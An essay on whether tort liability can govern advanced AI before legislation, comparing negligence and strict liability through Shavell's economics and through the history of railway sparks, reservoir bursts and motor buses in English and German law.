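# Can courts govern the harms of advanced AI before legislators act?

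## How liability works and how to judge it as a means of governing machines

Tort law is the body of rules under which a person can sue whoever harmed them through a wrong other than a breach of contract. Such a wrong is called a tort; French and German lawyers speak of delict or civil liability. The claimant is usually a private person or a firm, or sometimes a government, and usually seeks money, called damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a patient suing a surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. It describes the purposes of tort law as compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct and sometimes punishing it.

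Tort law can apply to a new machine before a legislature has learned what the machine does, drafted a statute and passed it, because everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that this duty covers today's most capable AI systems, as it does any new technology, from the first day of use. Lior (2024) goes further in *Holding AI Accountable*, arguing that tort doctrines are flexible by nature, which is why the tort system "has always been able to tackle new challenges" from technology, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. This historical claim can be tested against the record of earlier machines.

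### What a claimant must prove

Most tort claims over accidents are for negligence, in which the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a driver looking at a phone hits a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg. The driver owed the pedestrian a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person, and breached it by looking at the phone. Courts require causation in two senses. The collision would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the breach and the injury is direct enough for a court to think it right to make the driver pay. The second requirement usually rules out freak results that nobody could have anticipated. The broken leg is also damage of a kind that courts recognise, whereas lost revenue with no physical injury behind it often is not.

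A new machine can complicate any of these steps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer (the company that trained the underlying model) was careless. Under existing American doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, since a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss arises only in narrow circumstances. Breach is also hard to judge, because courts look to expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs, and a young industry may have few customs. On causation, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person may never learn that a thief used an AI system to steal their bank password.

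Under negligence, also called fault liability, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, though the claimant must still prove causation and damage. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) says that fault is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to certain especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, mixes the two. American lawyers often describe it as strict, but Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) explains that when the complaint concerns a product's design, courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. That is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary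 negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States at present.

### How judges come to a new rule

In common-law systems, which descend from England's, judges' decisions bind later courts and so make law. A judge faced with an unfamiliar machine looks for the most similar earlier case and reasons by analogy. For example, a judge might ask whether a steam engine on the road is more like a stagecoach, whose owner is liable for careless driving, or a tiger, whose keeper is liable for any harm it does. The judge then extends the old rule to the new facts or "distinguishes" the earlier case by pointing to a difference that justifies another result.

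The standard illustration is the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she fell ill after finding the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue on. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of care even without a contract. Lord Macmillan, in the majority, remarked that "the categories of negligence are never closed", and the law of negligence has kept expanding since, as the UBC Wiki records. Analogy gives judges a starting point but often leaves room for opposite answers, and the two dissenting judges in this case found no such duty in the same precedents.

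In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, judges interpret a comprehensive code. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code (article 1382 until 2016) obliges anyone whose fault causes harm to another to repair it. The article does not mention machines, so when a machine does the damage, the judge must decide what "fault" or "cause" means. Article 4 forbids judges to refuse a case because the law is silent, and article 5 forbids them to lay down general rules when they decide one. A French ruling therefore formally settles only the dispute before the court, but in practice a new reading of the code becomes law once the highest court has repeated it and lower courts follow. The main tort provision of the German code leaves less to interpretation because it names the interests it protects, including life, health and property. Scholars disagree about which legal family adapts better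 to new technology.

Neither kind of judge can open a case. Even a judge who knows about a dangerous machine has to wait until somebody brings a dispute about it to court. A court can sometimes grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, before any harm has happened, but someone still has to ask for it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, therefore calls the injunction "privately-initiated regulation".

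New rules therefore depend on accidents and on the parties fighting their case to the end, which most do not. Shavell cites figures showing that over 96 per cent of civil cases in American state courts in 1992 ended in settlement or otherwise without a trial. That figure overstates how much rule-making is lost, because judges make some law in rulings before trial, but a settlement pays the victim without changing the legal rule. A maker that fears a bad precedent can offer a generous settlement to avoid one. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when the parties do fight on, a final judgment may come years or even decades after the claim.

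### When a precaution pays

A rule that judges announce after an accident can prevent the next one only if makers expect to pay under it. The economics of this is simple in outline. Suppose that a precaution costs *B*. Let *p*₀ be the probability of an accident without the precaution and *p*₁ the probability with it, let *q* be the chance that the maker has to pay when an accident happens, and let *D* be the size of the award. Under strict liability, a maker who looks only at money takes the precaution if

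*B* < *q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*

In Shavell's worked example, an accident does harm worth 100, and the maker can take no care, moderate care or high care. The first four columns of the table below describe these choices. The remaining columns give the maker's total cost, which is the cost of care plus expected payouts.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Strict liability, all victims sue | Strict liability, half sue | Fault liability, half sue |
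|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Moderate care costs 3 and lowers expected harm by 5. High care costs another 3 but lowers expected harm by only 2 more, so only moderate care is worth the expense. If every victim sues and wins, strict liability puts the whole cost of accidents on the maker, who chooses moderate care because it gives the lowest total of care and expected harm, 13. Fault liability leads to the same choice if the court treats moderate care as reasonable care, because a maker who takes it spends 3 and owes nothing more.

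Now suppose that half the victims never sue, because they cannot tell who injured them or because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. Under strict liability, moderate care then saves the maker only 2.5 in payouts but still costs 3, so the maker stops taking it and the total cost to society rises from 13 to 15. Under fault liability, the maker continues to take moderate care because doing so eliminates the entire expected payout of 7.5. With these numbers, strict liability no longer gives the maker a financial reason to take moderate care once fewer than 60 per cent of victims sue, while fault liability does until the share falls below 20 per cent.

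Courts could fix the strict rule by raising the award. If half the victims sue, an award of 200 for a harm of 100 brings the expected saving back to 5. Shavell's general formula is to multiply the loss by the inverse of the probability of suit. Money that a court awards above the victim's loss to punish and deter is called punitive damages, although in this calculation the extra sum only makes up for the victims who do not sue.

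The advantage of fault liability in the table depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is and being able to tell whether the maker took it. Shavell works through a variant in which courts misjudge the maker's care by one level in either direction a third of the time, and by two levels one time in twenty. High care costs 5 and reduces the chance of an accident to 9 per cent, which is still not worth the cost to society. The maker chooses it anyway because the extra care makes a court less likely to find it negligent by mistake. Its expected cost is 5.45 with high care, 6.3 with moderate care and 9.3 with none. Unpredictable courts can therefore lead makers to take too much care as well as too little.

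Courts never consider some of the precautions that firms could have taken. Under a negligence rule, a firm may decide not to look for a safer design if it expects that no judge will learn of the opportunity. Looking could also create evidence that later proves the firm negligent. Under strict liability, a firm that expects to pay for every accident has reason to look.

Fault liability also has little effect on how many machines go into use. A careful maker in the table pays 3 for each machine, while the cost to society, including the accidents that still happen, is 13. A machine that brings in 8 is therefore profitable under fault liability even though it costs society more than it brings in. Under strict liability, if all victims sued, the maker would not build it. All these calculations assume that the maker can pay the award; harms too large for any defendant to pay for need a different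 analysis.

### Liability or regulation

Under regulation, unlike liability, officials tell makers what to do before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between the two.

One consideration is who knows more about the risk. If makers understand the dangers and possible remedies better than officials do, it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and charge them for the harm. AI seems to fit that description, since much of the expertise is in the companies that develop it. But Ramakrishnan concludes that developers who may have to pay for what they discover have a reason to avoid investigating their models' risks and to keep quiet about harms they find, even though society depends on them for most of what it knows about those risks and harms.

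The injurer's ability to pay matters because damages do not fully deter a defendant who cannot pay what a court would award (one who is "judgment-proof"). Regulation does not depend on the defendant's wealth in this way. The chance of escaping suit matters for the reason shown in the table, and it varies greatly between harms. The victim of a collision knows at once what happened and usually who did it. People who breathe in an odourless carcinogen, an example in Shavell's later survey, may not know it, and an inspector is more likely than they are to find out.

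A liability system incurs administrative costs only when someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell reports several estimates that put the cost of lawyers, courts and the parties' own time at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Accident insurance is much cheaper, with administrative costs sometimes below a tenth of what victims receive. Shavell infers that compensation cannot be the main justification for liability. If suing makers did not make them more careful, society would do better to insure the victims and abolish the tort system. People who believe that a wrongdoer owes redress to the person wronged will not accept this conclusion. Shavell grants that many people hold that belief, but leaves it out of his analysis for convenience.

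After weighing the four considerations, Shavell judged existing practice broadly sensible, in which liability deals with typical accidents and regulators control serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers too often escape paying. These results assume that firms calculate correctly and that a legislature is choosing between the options. Before a legislature acts, the alternative to liability is usually no control at all, which is easier to improve on than regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation of AI over tort law if they had to pick one, but they still want tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives.

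### Four questions for each machine

Four questions help judge from the evidence how well courts have filled such gaps, whether the machine is a Victorian railway or a chatbot. The first is how soon the courts acted, measured from the machine's first injuries to a ruling that made the law clear to victims and makers. If a good rule comes only after the machine is in wide use, the years when changing the design was cheapest have passed. The second is how consistent the courts were. Courts in different places may treat two people with the same injury differently, and in the United States each of the fifty states has its own tort law.

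On Shavell's reasoning, the most important question is whether liability changed what makers did, since insurance could have compensated the victims at lower cost. This is also the hardest question to answer. A maker may fit a better brake because of a judgment, because customers want it, or because an insurer insists on it, so a fall in accidents after a ruling does not by itself show that the ruling caused it.

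The remaining question is what legislators did after judges made a rule. They may have copied it into a statute, extended it, capped the damages or taken the whole class of claims away from the courts. Lior counts workers' compensation among the ways the tort system adapted to industry, but legislatures created those schemes, largely to replace lawsuits between workers and employers. A statute that replaces lawsuits can mean that the judges' rule had failed, or that it was working and the industry paying for it had influence in the legislature.

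## England: railway sparks, burst reservoirs and skidding buses

The draught that keeps a steam locomotive's fire hot also throws sparks and glowing coals out of the chimney. The first modern railway, the Stockton and Darlington in the north of England, opened in 1825. By 1832 Marshall Fowler had written to its directors twice about fire damage to a plantation. *Railway sparks* (Wilde, 2019) traces the lawsuits over such fires up to 1968, when British Railways ran its last scheduled steam trains, and includes many cases that were never published in the law reports.

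A partial remedy, the spark arrester, existed almost from the start. It was a wire mesh, fixed over the chimney or in the smokebox below it, that caught hot coals. The mesh also obstructed the draught, which made the engine lose power and burn more fuel, so most companies did not want it.

At first the railways settled fire claims. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that railways found it worthwhile to pay the owners of burnt haystacks and "keep it quiet". The committee concluded that no spark arrester yet worked well enough for Parliament to require one. It recommended that railways should have to pay for all fire damage, through a quick and cheap procedure, so that they would adopt any better device as soon as somebody invented it. This was already the economic case for strict liability, but Parliament did not act on it. In 1842 Lord Howick tried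 to add a similar clause to a railway bill, but William Gladstone, the minister in charge, refused to delay the bill for it, which left the question to the courts for the next 63 years.

### How the courts lowered the standard

In *Aldridge v Great Western Railway* (1841), the judges held that the owner of a burnt stack of beans had to prove the railway's negligence. *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway* (1846) made negligence easy to prove. Chief Justice Tindal called the locomotive "an agent of an extremely dangerous and unruly character", accepted expert evidence that only spark arresters could control the sparks, and found the lack of them "abundant" evidence of carelessness. In 1858 a landowner near Wokingham won damages for a plantation of young firs by proving only that the sparks came from a train. By then, Wilde concludes, courts presumed negligence from the fire, and a railway could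 rebut this only by showing that it had fitted arresters.

George Bramwell, a judge with a keen interest in economics, wanted to go further. In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway*, sparks had destroyed eight acres of woodland, and both sides accepted that the company had made the engine as safe as practicable. The landowner's lawyers compared the locomotive to a tiger. In 1858 Bramwell held the company liable, reasoning that if an engine habitually started fires despite every precaution, running it was itself blameworthy. He explained in a later case that railways must "pay their expenses", and that a burnt wood was one of them.

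An appeal court reversed him in 1860, relying on statutory authority, the defence that the legislature authorised the harmful activity. The defence went back to *R v Pease* (1832), a prosecution of the Stockton and Darlington Railway after its engines frightened horses on a nearby road and caused carriages to overturn. The company's private Act allowed it to run locomotives, under a clause its own solicitor had inserted, and the court reasoned that Parliament must therefore have accepted the harm that locomotives inevitably do. In *Vaughan*, Chief Justice Cockburn agreed that a person who keeps a dangerous thing is normally liable without negligence, but held that a railway with statutory powers, as nearly all had, was not liable if it took every precaution.

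Statutory authority never excused negligence, so it need not have ended the demand for spark arresters. Over the next forty years the companies weakened that demand in court. The judge in *Fremantle* (1861) told the jury to weigh the risk of fire against the cost and trouble of the remedy, and later judges repeated the instruction. This definition of reasonable care is close to Shavell's, but it required juries of farmers and shopkeepers to assess locomotive engineering.

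The companies argued that other equipment made spark arresters unnecessary. A brick arch in the firebox helped coal burn more completely, and a "vortex" blast-pipe evened out the draught. Both reduced sparks somewhat. Claimants later pointed to the extended smokebox, which had room for a mesh that interfered less with the engine. The table lists the main equipment cases.

| Case | Equipment on the engine | Result |
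|---|---|---|
| *Piggot* (1846) | No arrester | Claimant won |
| *Fremantle* (1861) | Apparently no arrester | Claimant won |
| *Dimmock* (1866) | No arrester | Company won |
| *Davies* (1870) | Brick arch, no arrester | Judges set aside a verdict for the claimant; second jury could not agree |
| *Sexton* (1877) | Brick arch, damaged arrester | Claimant won |
| *Groom* (1892) | Brick arch, no arrester | Company won |
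| *Port-Glasgow* (1893) | Vortex blast-pipe, no arrester | Company won |
| *Clive* (1893) | No arrester or substitute | Claimant won |
| *Shaftesbury* (1895) | Vortex blast-pipe, no arrester | Judges reversed an award to the claimant |
| *Twinch* (1900) | Brick arch, no extended smokebox | Claimant won |
| *Hipkin* (1901) | Brick arch, no extended smokebox | First jury could not agree; company won the retrial |

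*Twinch* and *Hipkin* were tried a year apart and involved the same technology, the same barrister for the claimant and one of the same expert witnesses for the railway. In *Twinch* the sparks came from the first of two engines pulling a train. The second engine had an extended smokebox, and witnesses saw no sparks from it. The judge steered the jury towards finding for the claimant. In *Hipkin* a different judge told the jury that it could presume that a railway with statutory powers used the best kind of engine.

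The companies had the advantage in expert witnesses. In *Groom*, the claimant called a marine engineer and a man who had spent most of his career on Indian railways. The Great Western called its own chief locomotive engineer and senior engineers from other lines, and the jury took ten minutes. *Port-Glasgow*, the case that settled the legal standard, reached the House of Lords in 1893. The Lords held that a railway must use the "best practicable means" of preventing sparks, and that a vortex blast-pipe was enough. The company admitted that it had never tried the blast-pipe together with an arrester. Two years later, in *Shaftesbury*, a jury found that adding an arrester would have minimised the danger, but the judges ruled that failing to do the best thing was not negligence.

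Claimants therefore had to prove that an arrester would work on a modern engine, but only the railways could afford to run the trials, and the law did not oblige them to do so. Economists see this as a weakness of fault liability, since a firm may gain by not looking for a safer design. *Sexton* also gave companies a reason to be wary of fitting arresters. The engine in that case had an arrester in such bad repair that two engineers could shake hands through a gap in it, and the railway lost. Wilde thinks that the railway might have done better with no arrester at all, because fitting one suggested that it considered one necessary.

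### What the lawsuits did to locomotives

The best test of the early, demanding rule is how the company that lost *Piggot* behaved afterwards. Thirteen years later the Eastern Counties Railway was in court again over a burnt field of oats, and its barrister conceded the case for £137 5s. Wilde found that the company still did not routinely fit spark arresters. The only engines known to have them worked in London's docks, where the arresters protected valuable merchandise. Occasional payments of that size were presumably cheaper than the extra fuel that engines with arresters burned.

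Other motives had more visible effects. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway used spark arresters in the 1830s because its engines had set fire to its own cotton cargoes. Witnesses in *Groom* testified that the London and North Western had arresters on only 24 of its 2,621 engines, all of them shunting engines in docks with special regulations. Railways adopted the brick arch when they switched from coke to coal, and its inventor estimated that it had saved one company £50,000 in fuel. They also adopted the vortex blast-pipe to save fuel.

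About a third of British locomotives had spark arresters by 1892, according to the evidence in *Groom*, and some companies may have fitted them for fear of being sued. The clearest sign of such an influence is the work of Dugald Drummond, a locomotive designer who gave evidence for the railways in *Port-Glasgow*, *Twinch* and *Hipkin*. By late 1901 Drummond was testing his own arrester between London and Salisbury. A *Times* correspondent who rode on the engine reported no sparks and no loss of power when pulling a 300-ton train. Wilde suggests that the litigation may have prompted this design, though if so, it took sixty years of reported cases.

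The judge in *Twinch* believed that stricter law would have worked faster, because foreign railways that had to pay for every fire had a reason to "protect their own pockets". French railways were under stricter liability and ran fast express engines with extended smokeboxes, but France also regulated locomotive design directly, so the design can't be credited to liability alone. American and Australian courts treated an arrester as the minimum even though they based liability on fault, as English courts did. But the fuel and climate differed from England's, since American engines often burned wood, which throws more sparks, and a fire in dry country could spread for miles.

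At the end of the Second World War, British courts still disagreed about whether it was negligent to run steam engines without modern spark arresters. In *Parker* (1945), Mr Justice Denning found a railway negligent for not fitting one that combined a mesh with a smoother draught. A year later, in *Sellwood*, another judge excused the lack of the same device because of wartime conditions, but found for the claimant on thin evidence of careless driving or firing. By 1951 the nationalised railway was fitting arresters to all its new steam engines. It did not generally fit them to older engines, and it replaced steam before the problem was solved. Wilde concludes that the common law "failed spectacularly" to make up for the absence of a statute.

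### The Railway Fires Act

By 1899 farmers' associations were collecting reports of burnt crops and asking for legislation. Farmers' insurance often excluded crops within 100 yards of a railway. In 1900 Arthur Jeffreys, a landowner and Member of Parliament, introduced a bill to make railways strictly liable, without limit, for damage to crops. That bill and two later versions failed. The government supported a fourth in 1905, on the understanding that a committee would amend it.

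Railway companies lobbied hard before the committee met. Sir Frederick Banbury, chairman of the Great Northern Railway, was among the bill's fiercest opponents in the Commons and took a prominent part in the committee. The committee kept strict liability but capped each claim at £100 and gave farmers seven days to claim. The Commons relaxed the deadline slightly, requiring farmers to notify the railway within seven days and send details within fourteen. The Railway Fires Act 1905 did not cover buildings, moorland or people, so the owner of a burnt barn would have had to prove negligence. So would the family of a passenger who died in 1906 after a spark set fire to her clothes on a station platform. Parliament raised the cap to £200 in 1923 and left it there until 1981. Wilde found no evidence that the Act gave railways any further reason to prevent sparks.

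In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou used woods burnt by railway sparks as an example of a cost that a business imposes on outsiders. He usually favoured government action to make the business bear such costs. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that government action had produced the uncompensated fires in England, because Acts of Parliament authorised the railways. Coase also denied that making railways pay was always best. A farmer who receives the full price of a burnt crop has no reason to plant something less flammable beside the line, even if that would be the cheapest way to prevent the loss.

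The legal historian Brian Simpson objected in the 1990s that judges, not Parliament, had created the defence of statutory authority. Coase answered that Parliament could have removed it in 1905 and chose not to. Wilde's evidence supports each of them for a different period: judges created the defence, and the members of Parliament who weakened the 1905 bill knew that the defence protected the railways. Coase mentioned spark arresters only in passing, although most of the litigation was about whether they were a cheap enough precaution.

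### Burst reservoirs and *Rylands v Fletcher*

English judges did adopt strict liability for escaping water in the 1860s. The leading authority is the House of Lords' 1868 judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Two mill owners had employed an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The site lay over disused mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, that nobody had known about. The builders found the shafts but did not take proper care over them. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through, ran along old workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners themselves had not been careless.

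Mr Justice Blackburn, giving the appeal court's judgment in 1866, held the mill owners liable all the same. Under his rule, a landholder who for his own purposes brings in and stores something likely to cause harm if it escapes does so "at his peril". If it escapes, he must pay for the natural consequences, however careful he was. He might be excused if the victim was to blame or if the escape was an act of God. Blackburn's examples included straying cattle, sewage and the fumes of a neighbour's alkali works. In the law report *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks Plaintiffs in Error; and Thomas Fletcher*, the mill owners' counsel protested that this would make people responsible for every mischief they caused, even unconsciously. The House of Lords upheld the rule, but Lord Cairns spoke of a "non-natural use" of land, a phrase that later courts could read narrowly.

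Simpson connected the decision with two disasters. The Bilberry dam burst above Holmfirth, a Yorkshire cloth town, in 1852, and the new Dale Dyke dam above Sheffield in 1864. Ewen (2014), in *Socio-technological disasters and engineering expertise in Victorian Britain*, gives 81 deaths for the first flood and an official figure of 250 for the second, which also destroyed or emptied some 800 houses. According to *Slips and spillages*, a chapter of *Waterscapes*, nobody tested the ground at Bilberry before building, and the foundations at Dale Dyke were not dug deep enough to reveal an old landslip.

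Parliament responded before the judges did. After the Holmfirth flood, it gave companies powers to build reservoirs only if they accepted a duty to compensate the victims of a breach, terms that lawyers called "Holmfirth clauses". A more general bill would have made such liability standard and set up an inspectorate, but its supporters dropped it in 1867, after Blackburn's ruling. The reservoir in *Rylands* stood on private land and needed no Act, so no clause applied to it. The judges gave its neighbours similar protection. It is plausible that the floods influenced them, but the evidence is timing and public feeling. Neither Lord Cairns nor Lord Cranworth, who gave the two opinions in the House of Lords, mentioned the floods.

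Strict liability did not create an inspectorate for dams. In 1889, when a Member of Parliament asked for an independent inspection of Liverpool's large new dam at Vyrnwy in Wales, the responsible minister replied that the government had no legal power to make one. Claimants also still had to prove causation. In 1880, less than a year after Leeds opened a reservoir at Fewston, the village beside it began to slide downhill. A geologist hired by the city blamed naturally unstable ground and three wet years. *Slips and spillages* doubts that the reservoir played no part, but the geologist's report allowed the city to deny liability.

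### Passengers, traction engines and buses

In 1868 Blackburn applied his words to a locomotive in *Jones v Festiniog Railway*, where sparks had burnt a haystack and the building that housed it. The company's 1832 Act did not mention steam locomotives, so statutory authority did not protect the company, and it was liable without proof of negligence. Few other railways had an Act so old or so narrow.

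Injured railway passengers could not rely on strict liability either. Between 1872 and 1875 about 1,300 people a year died on the railways and more than 4,000 were injured. Over half were railway employees, who faced separate obstacles when they sued their employers. Passengers sued under their contract with the railway. In *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869) the court held that this contract promised only reasonable care, because it would be unjust to hold a company to a promise of perfect safety that it could not keep. Blackburn had favoured strict liability at an earlier stage of the case. The court's decision was odd because railways were usually liable for damaged freight even when they were not at fault.

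Strict liability lasted longer on the roads. *Powell v Fall* (1880) concerned a haystack set on fire by a traction engine, a steam engine used on roads. The owner relied on an 1861 Act regulating such engines. Bramwell, by now a judge of the Court of Appeal, refused to treat regulation as permission to do damage. He said the owner should pay if the engine earned enough to cover the harm it did, and that the public was better off without an engine that did not. For the next 25 years, a farmer whose hay caught fire could recover damages without proving fault if the spark came from a traction engine, but usually not if it came from a railway engine. Arthur Balfour, then the government's leader in the House of Commons, called this a "curious discrepancy" in 1900.

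Lawyers at first expected the law to treat motor cars like traction engines. The legal scholar J. R. Spencer, quoted by Wilde, judged that English courts "came within a whisker" of doing so. The question came to the Court of Appeal in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1909). The plaintiff was travelling on a motor bus at about five miles an hour when it skidded on a greasy road and hit a lamp post. She hurt her foot getting out. Her lawyers argued that the driver had been negligent and that the company had created a nuisance by sending out a machine that it knew would skid in the wet. The jury found that there was a nuisance, but the trial judge overrode that finding.

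The Court of Appeal also found for the company. The judges said that motor buses skidded but horses also bolted and fell, and that it was not for a court to decide which kind of vehicle was safer. A claimant therefore had to prove negligence, and a majority thought the evidence was too weak. Blackburn himself had written in *Rylands* that people who use the highway accept its unavoidable risks. The court in effect treated the motor bus like any other vehicle, whereas Bramwell had asked whether the business could pay for the harm it caused.

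In 1923, claimants relied instead on a breach of safety regulations, after a lorry's axle broke and a wheel came off and damaged another vehicle. The lorry did not meet the regulations, but its owners had recently sent it to competent mechanics. The Court of Appeal held that the regulations created a duty to the public, enforceable by a fine, and gave the injured party no right to damages.

Under these rulings, a pedestrian hit by a car got nothing from the driver unless somebody could prove the driver was at fault. The first national count, in 1926, recorded 4,886 deaths in some 124,000 road accidents, and by the mid-1960s almost 8,000 people were dying each year. There is no figure for how many victims went unpaid because fault could not be proved. Insurance, which Parliament made compulsory for drivers in 1930, ensured that a successful claimant would get the money, and some judges set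 the standard of driving very high because they knew an insurer would pay, as Denning admitted in 1971. But even a successful claim required a costly inquiry into fault, which most other European countries avoided by making liability for road accidents stricter. Official proposals to change the English rule were never adopted.

*Ordeal by water and fire*, in Solicitors Journal, describes how the House of Lords later tried to restrict *Rylands* and how Australian courts abolished it by absorbing it into negligence.

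### Did the judges subsidise industry?

The American historian Morton Horwitz offered an explanation for this pattern in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977). He argued that courts before industrialisation generally made people pay for the harm they caused, and that nineteenth-century judges replaced that principle with negligence to spare new businesses the cost of accidents, so victims in effect subsidised economic growth. English railways did receive such a subsidy, because farmers bore the cost of uncompensated fires.

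It is much harder to show that judges intended it. Many came from landowning families and had little reason to favour railways over farms. Bramwell, the judge most determined to make industry pay, admired Adam Smith. Horwitz's starting point is also doubtful. The American scholar Robert Rabin argued in 1981 that many victims had no claim at all before the rise of negligence, so fault liability often gave people new rights. The road cases fit this account, since courts already based coach owners' liability on careless driving before there were steam engines to protect.

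The timing also doesn't fit a policy of protecting young industries. Judges presumed the railways negligent in 1846, when they were new, and were most lenient in the 1890s, when the companies were rich and established. Wilde explains that people had come to see trains as a normal part of the landscape, so the victim now had to show what was abnormal about the train that started the fire. The companies also used the same experts and arguments in case after case, while each farmer usually sued once.

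Martín-Casals, in *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault*, compares how the law treated railway sparks in England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and finds no legal solution that seems designed to subsidise industry. Prussia, which was just as eager for railways, made them strictly liable by statute in 1838. Martín-Casals points out that English railways had paid landowners very high prices for their land, which helps explain why judges were reluctant to make them pay again for burnt crops. Opponents of the 1905 bill used the same argument in Parliament. The bill's supporters replied that many farmers were tenants and had never received that money.

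## Germany: strict liability by statute and courts that would not extend it

The German kingdom of Prussia set a liability rule for railways before they had had much time to cause injuries. It enacted a Railway Act in 1838, four days after its first line opened between Berlin and Potsdam. Section 25 made a railway company liable for all damage that its transport caused to passengers and freight, and to other people and their property. The company could escape liability only by proving that the injured person was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the damage. The dangerous nature of railways did not count as such an event. In Britain, a House of Commons committee had recommended a similar rule two years earlier, but only for fires, and Parliament had not acted on it.

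The ministry's draft of section 25 based liability on fault. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, Prussia's most eminent legal scholar and a member of its Council of State, persuaded the Council to adopt strict liability instead. He pointed out that victims would often be unable to tell which employee had made a mistake, and that sometimes nobody had made one. Fast steam engines had started many fires in England, and no one seemed to have found a way to prevent the fires yet. Savigny thought it fair for the company to pay for dangers it could not remove from its business, since otherwise travellers and neighbours would bear the loss.

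Brüggemeier (2012), in *Risk and Strict Liability*, traces the new rule's protection of passengers and freight to a Roman rule under which shipmasters, innkeepers and stable-keepers were liable for their customers' goods even without fault. The argument for protecting landowners was based on expropriation. The state had already forced them to give up land for the tracks, and, as Martín-Casals reports, Savigny thought that leaving fire damage uncompensated would take still more property for the companies' benefit.

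Savigny did not propose strict liability for factories or steamboats, although they used similar engines. He reasoned that a railway is too long for anyone to guard all of it. This distinction is thin, since a boiler can also explode without anyone's fault, but it had a lasting effect. German strict liability began as a rule about railways, and victims of other dangerous machines could not rely on it. Savigny was also not trying to make engines safer. He assumed the fires could not be prevented, although English railways already had a crude spark arrester.

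### How the Prussian Act lost its force

Under the rule of contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness had helped even slightly to cause the harm received nothing, and the railways used this defence successfully. They could also contract out of section 25, and regularly did so with passengers and employees. A commercial code ended this practice for transport contracts in 1861, and a Prussian statute of 1869 ended it for the rest, mainly employment contracts.

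Judges narrowed the Act further by refusing to compensate consequential losses and denying claims by landowners who had a contract with the railway or had lost land to it through expropriation. Brüggemeier compares this with Coase's later reasoning, presumably because an owner already dealing with the railway could have included the risk of fire in the price. Martín-Casals finds that the courts rejected most landowners' claims on various grounds.

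The courts were more generous to railway workers in one respect. The drafters had thought of employees only as people who might cause accidents, but the courts let them claim under section 25 as victims. Employees suffered about 76 per cent of the injuries between 1851 and 1879, according to German studies cited in Ernst's *General introduction*. The same studies attributed about 90 per cent of accidents to the employees' own fault. If courts accepted anything like that figure, contributory negligence would have barred most of these claims too.

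Strict liability did not visibly slow the growth of Prussia's railways, which went from no track in 1836 to almost 27,000 kilometres by 1879. But this is weak evidence that a new industry can bear the cost of its accidents, because the railway companies often avoided paying it.

### Sparks outside Prussia

In German states without such a statute, judges had to decide spark cases under a general law that required fault. The Court of Appeal in Munich kept this requirement in name only. In 1853 it reasoned that sparks could only escape through an employee's negligence or inadequate precautions. In 1861 it held that running a locomotive is "necessarily a culpable act". Bramwell had said much the same in *Vaughan* in 1858, but an English appeal court reversed that decision in 1860.

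Other German judges relied on property law. A landowner can normally obtain an injunction against a neighbour who interferes with the land, but courts would not stop a railway that had a public licence. In 1859 a court likened the owner of burnt land to someone whose land the state had expropriated, and awarded damages although the railway had both a licence and the best available equipment. In 1886 the Reichsgericht, the highest civil court of the German Empire, took the same view. It expressly found that the railway was not at fault, but held that the owner was entitled to damages because the licence had removed the right to an injunction and the owner would have had no protection without them.

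In *Vaughan* official permission to run trains had excused the railway. For the Reichsgericht it was the reason to pay the neighbours.

The German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, did not provide for damages in this situation, but the Reichsgericht awarded them in two decisions of 1904. German judges were therefore capable of filling a gap in a code. But the remedy protected land, so a passenger whose clothes caught fire on a platform could not have used it.

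### A statute for each machine

The Imperial Liability Act of 1871 made railway companies across Germany strictly liable for passengers and bystanders killed or injured in the operation of the railway. A company could avoid liability only by proving an act of God or the victim's own fault, and it could not contract out of it. The Act did not cover damage to property, and its drafters gave no reason for the omission. Section 25 therefore remained in force for property in Prussia until a national statute replaced it in 1940.

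The overlap produced odd results. Under the Civil Code, a victim's carelessness reduces the damages instead of eliminating them. The Reichsgericht applied this rule to the 1871 Act in 1902, but in 1906 it held that carelessness still barred all recovery under the 1838 Act. A slightly careless passenger could therefore recover reduced damages for an injury, while an equally careless Prussian farmer could recover nothing.

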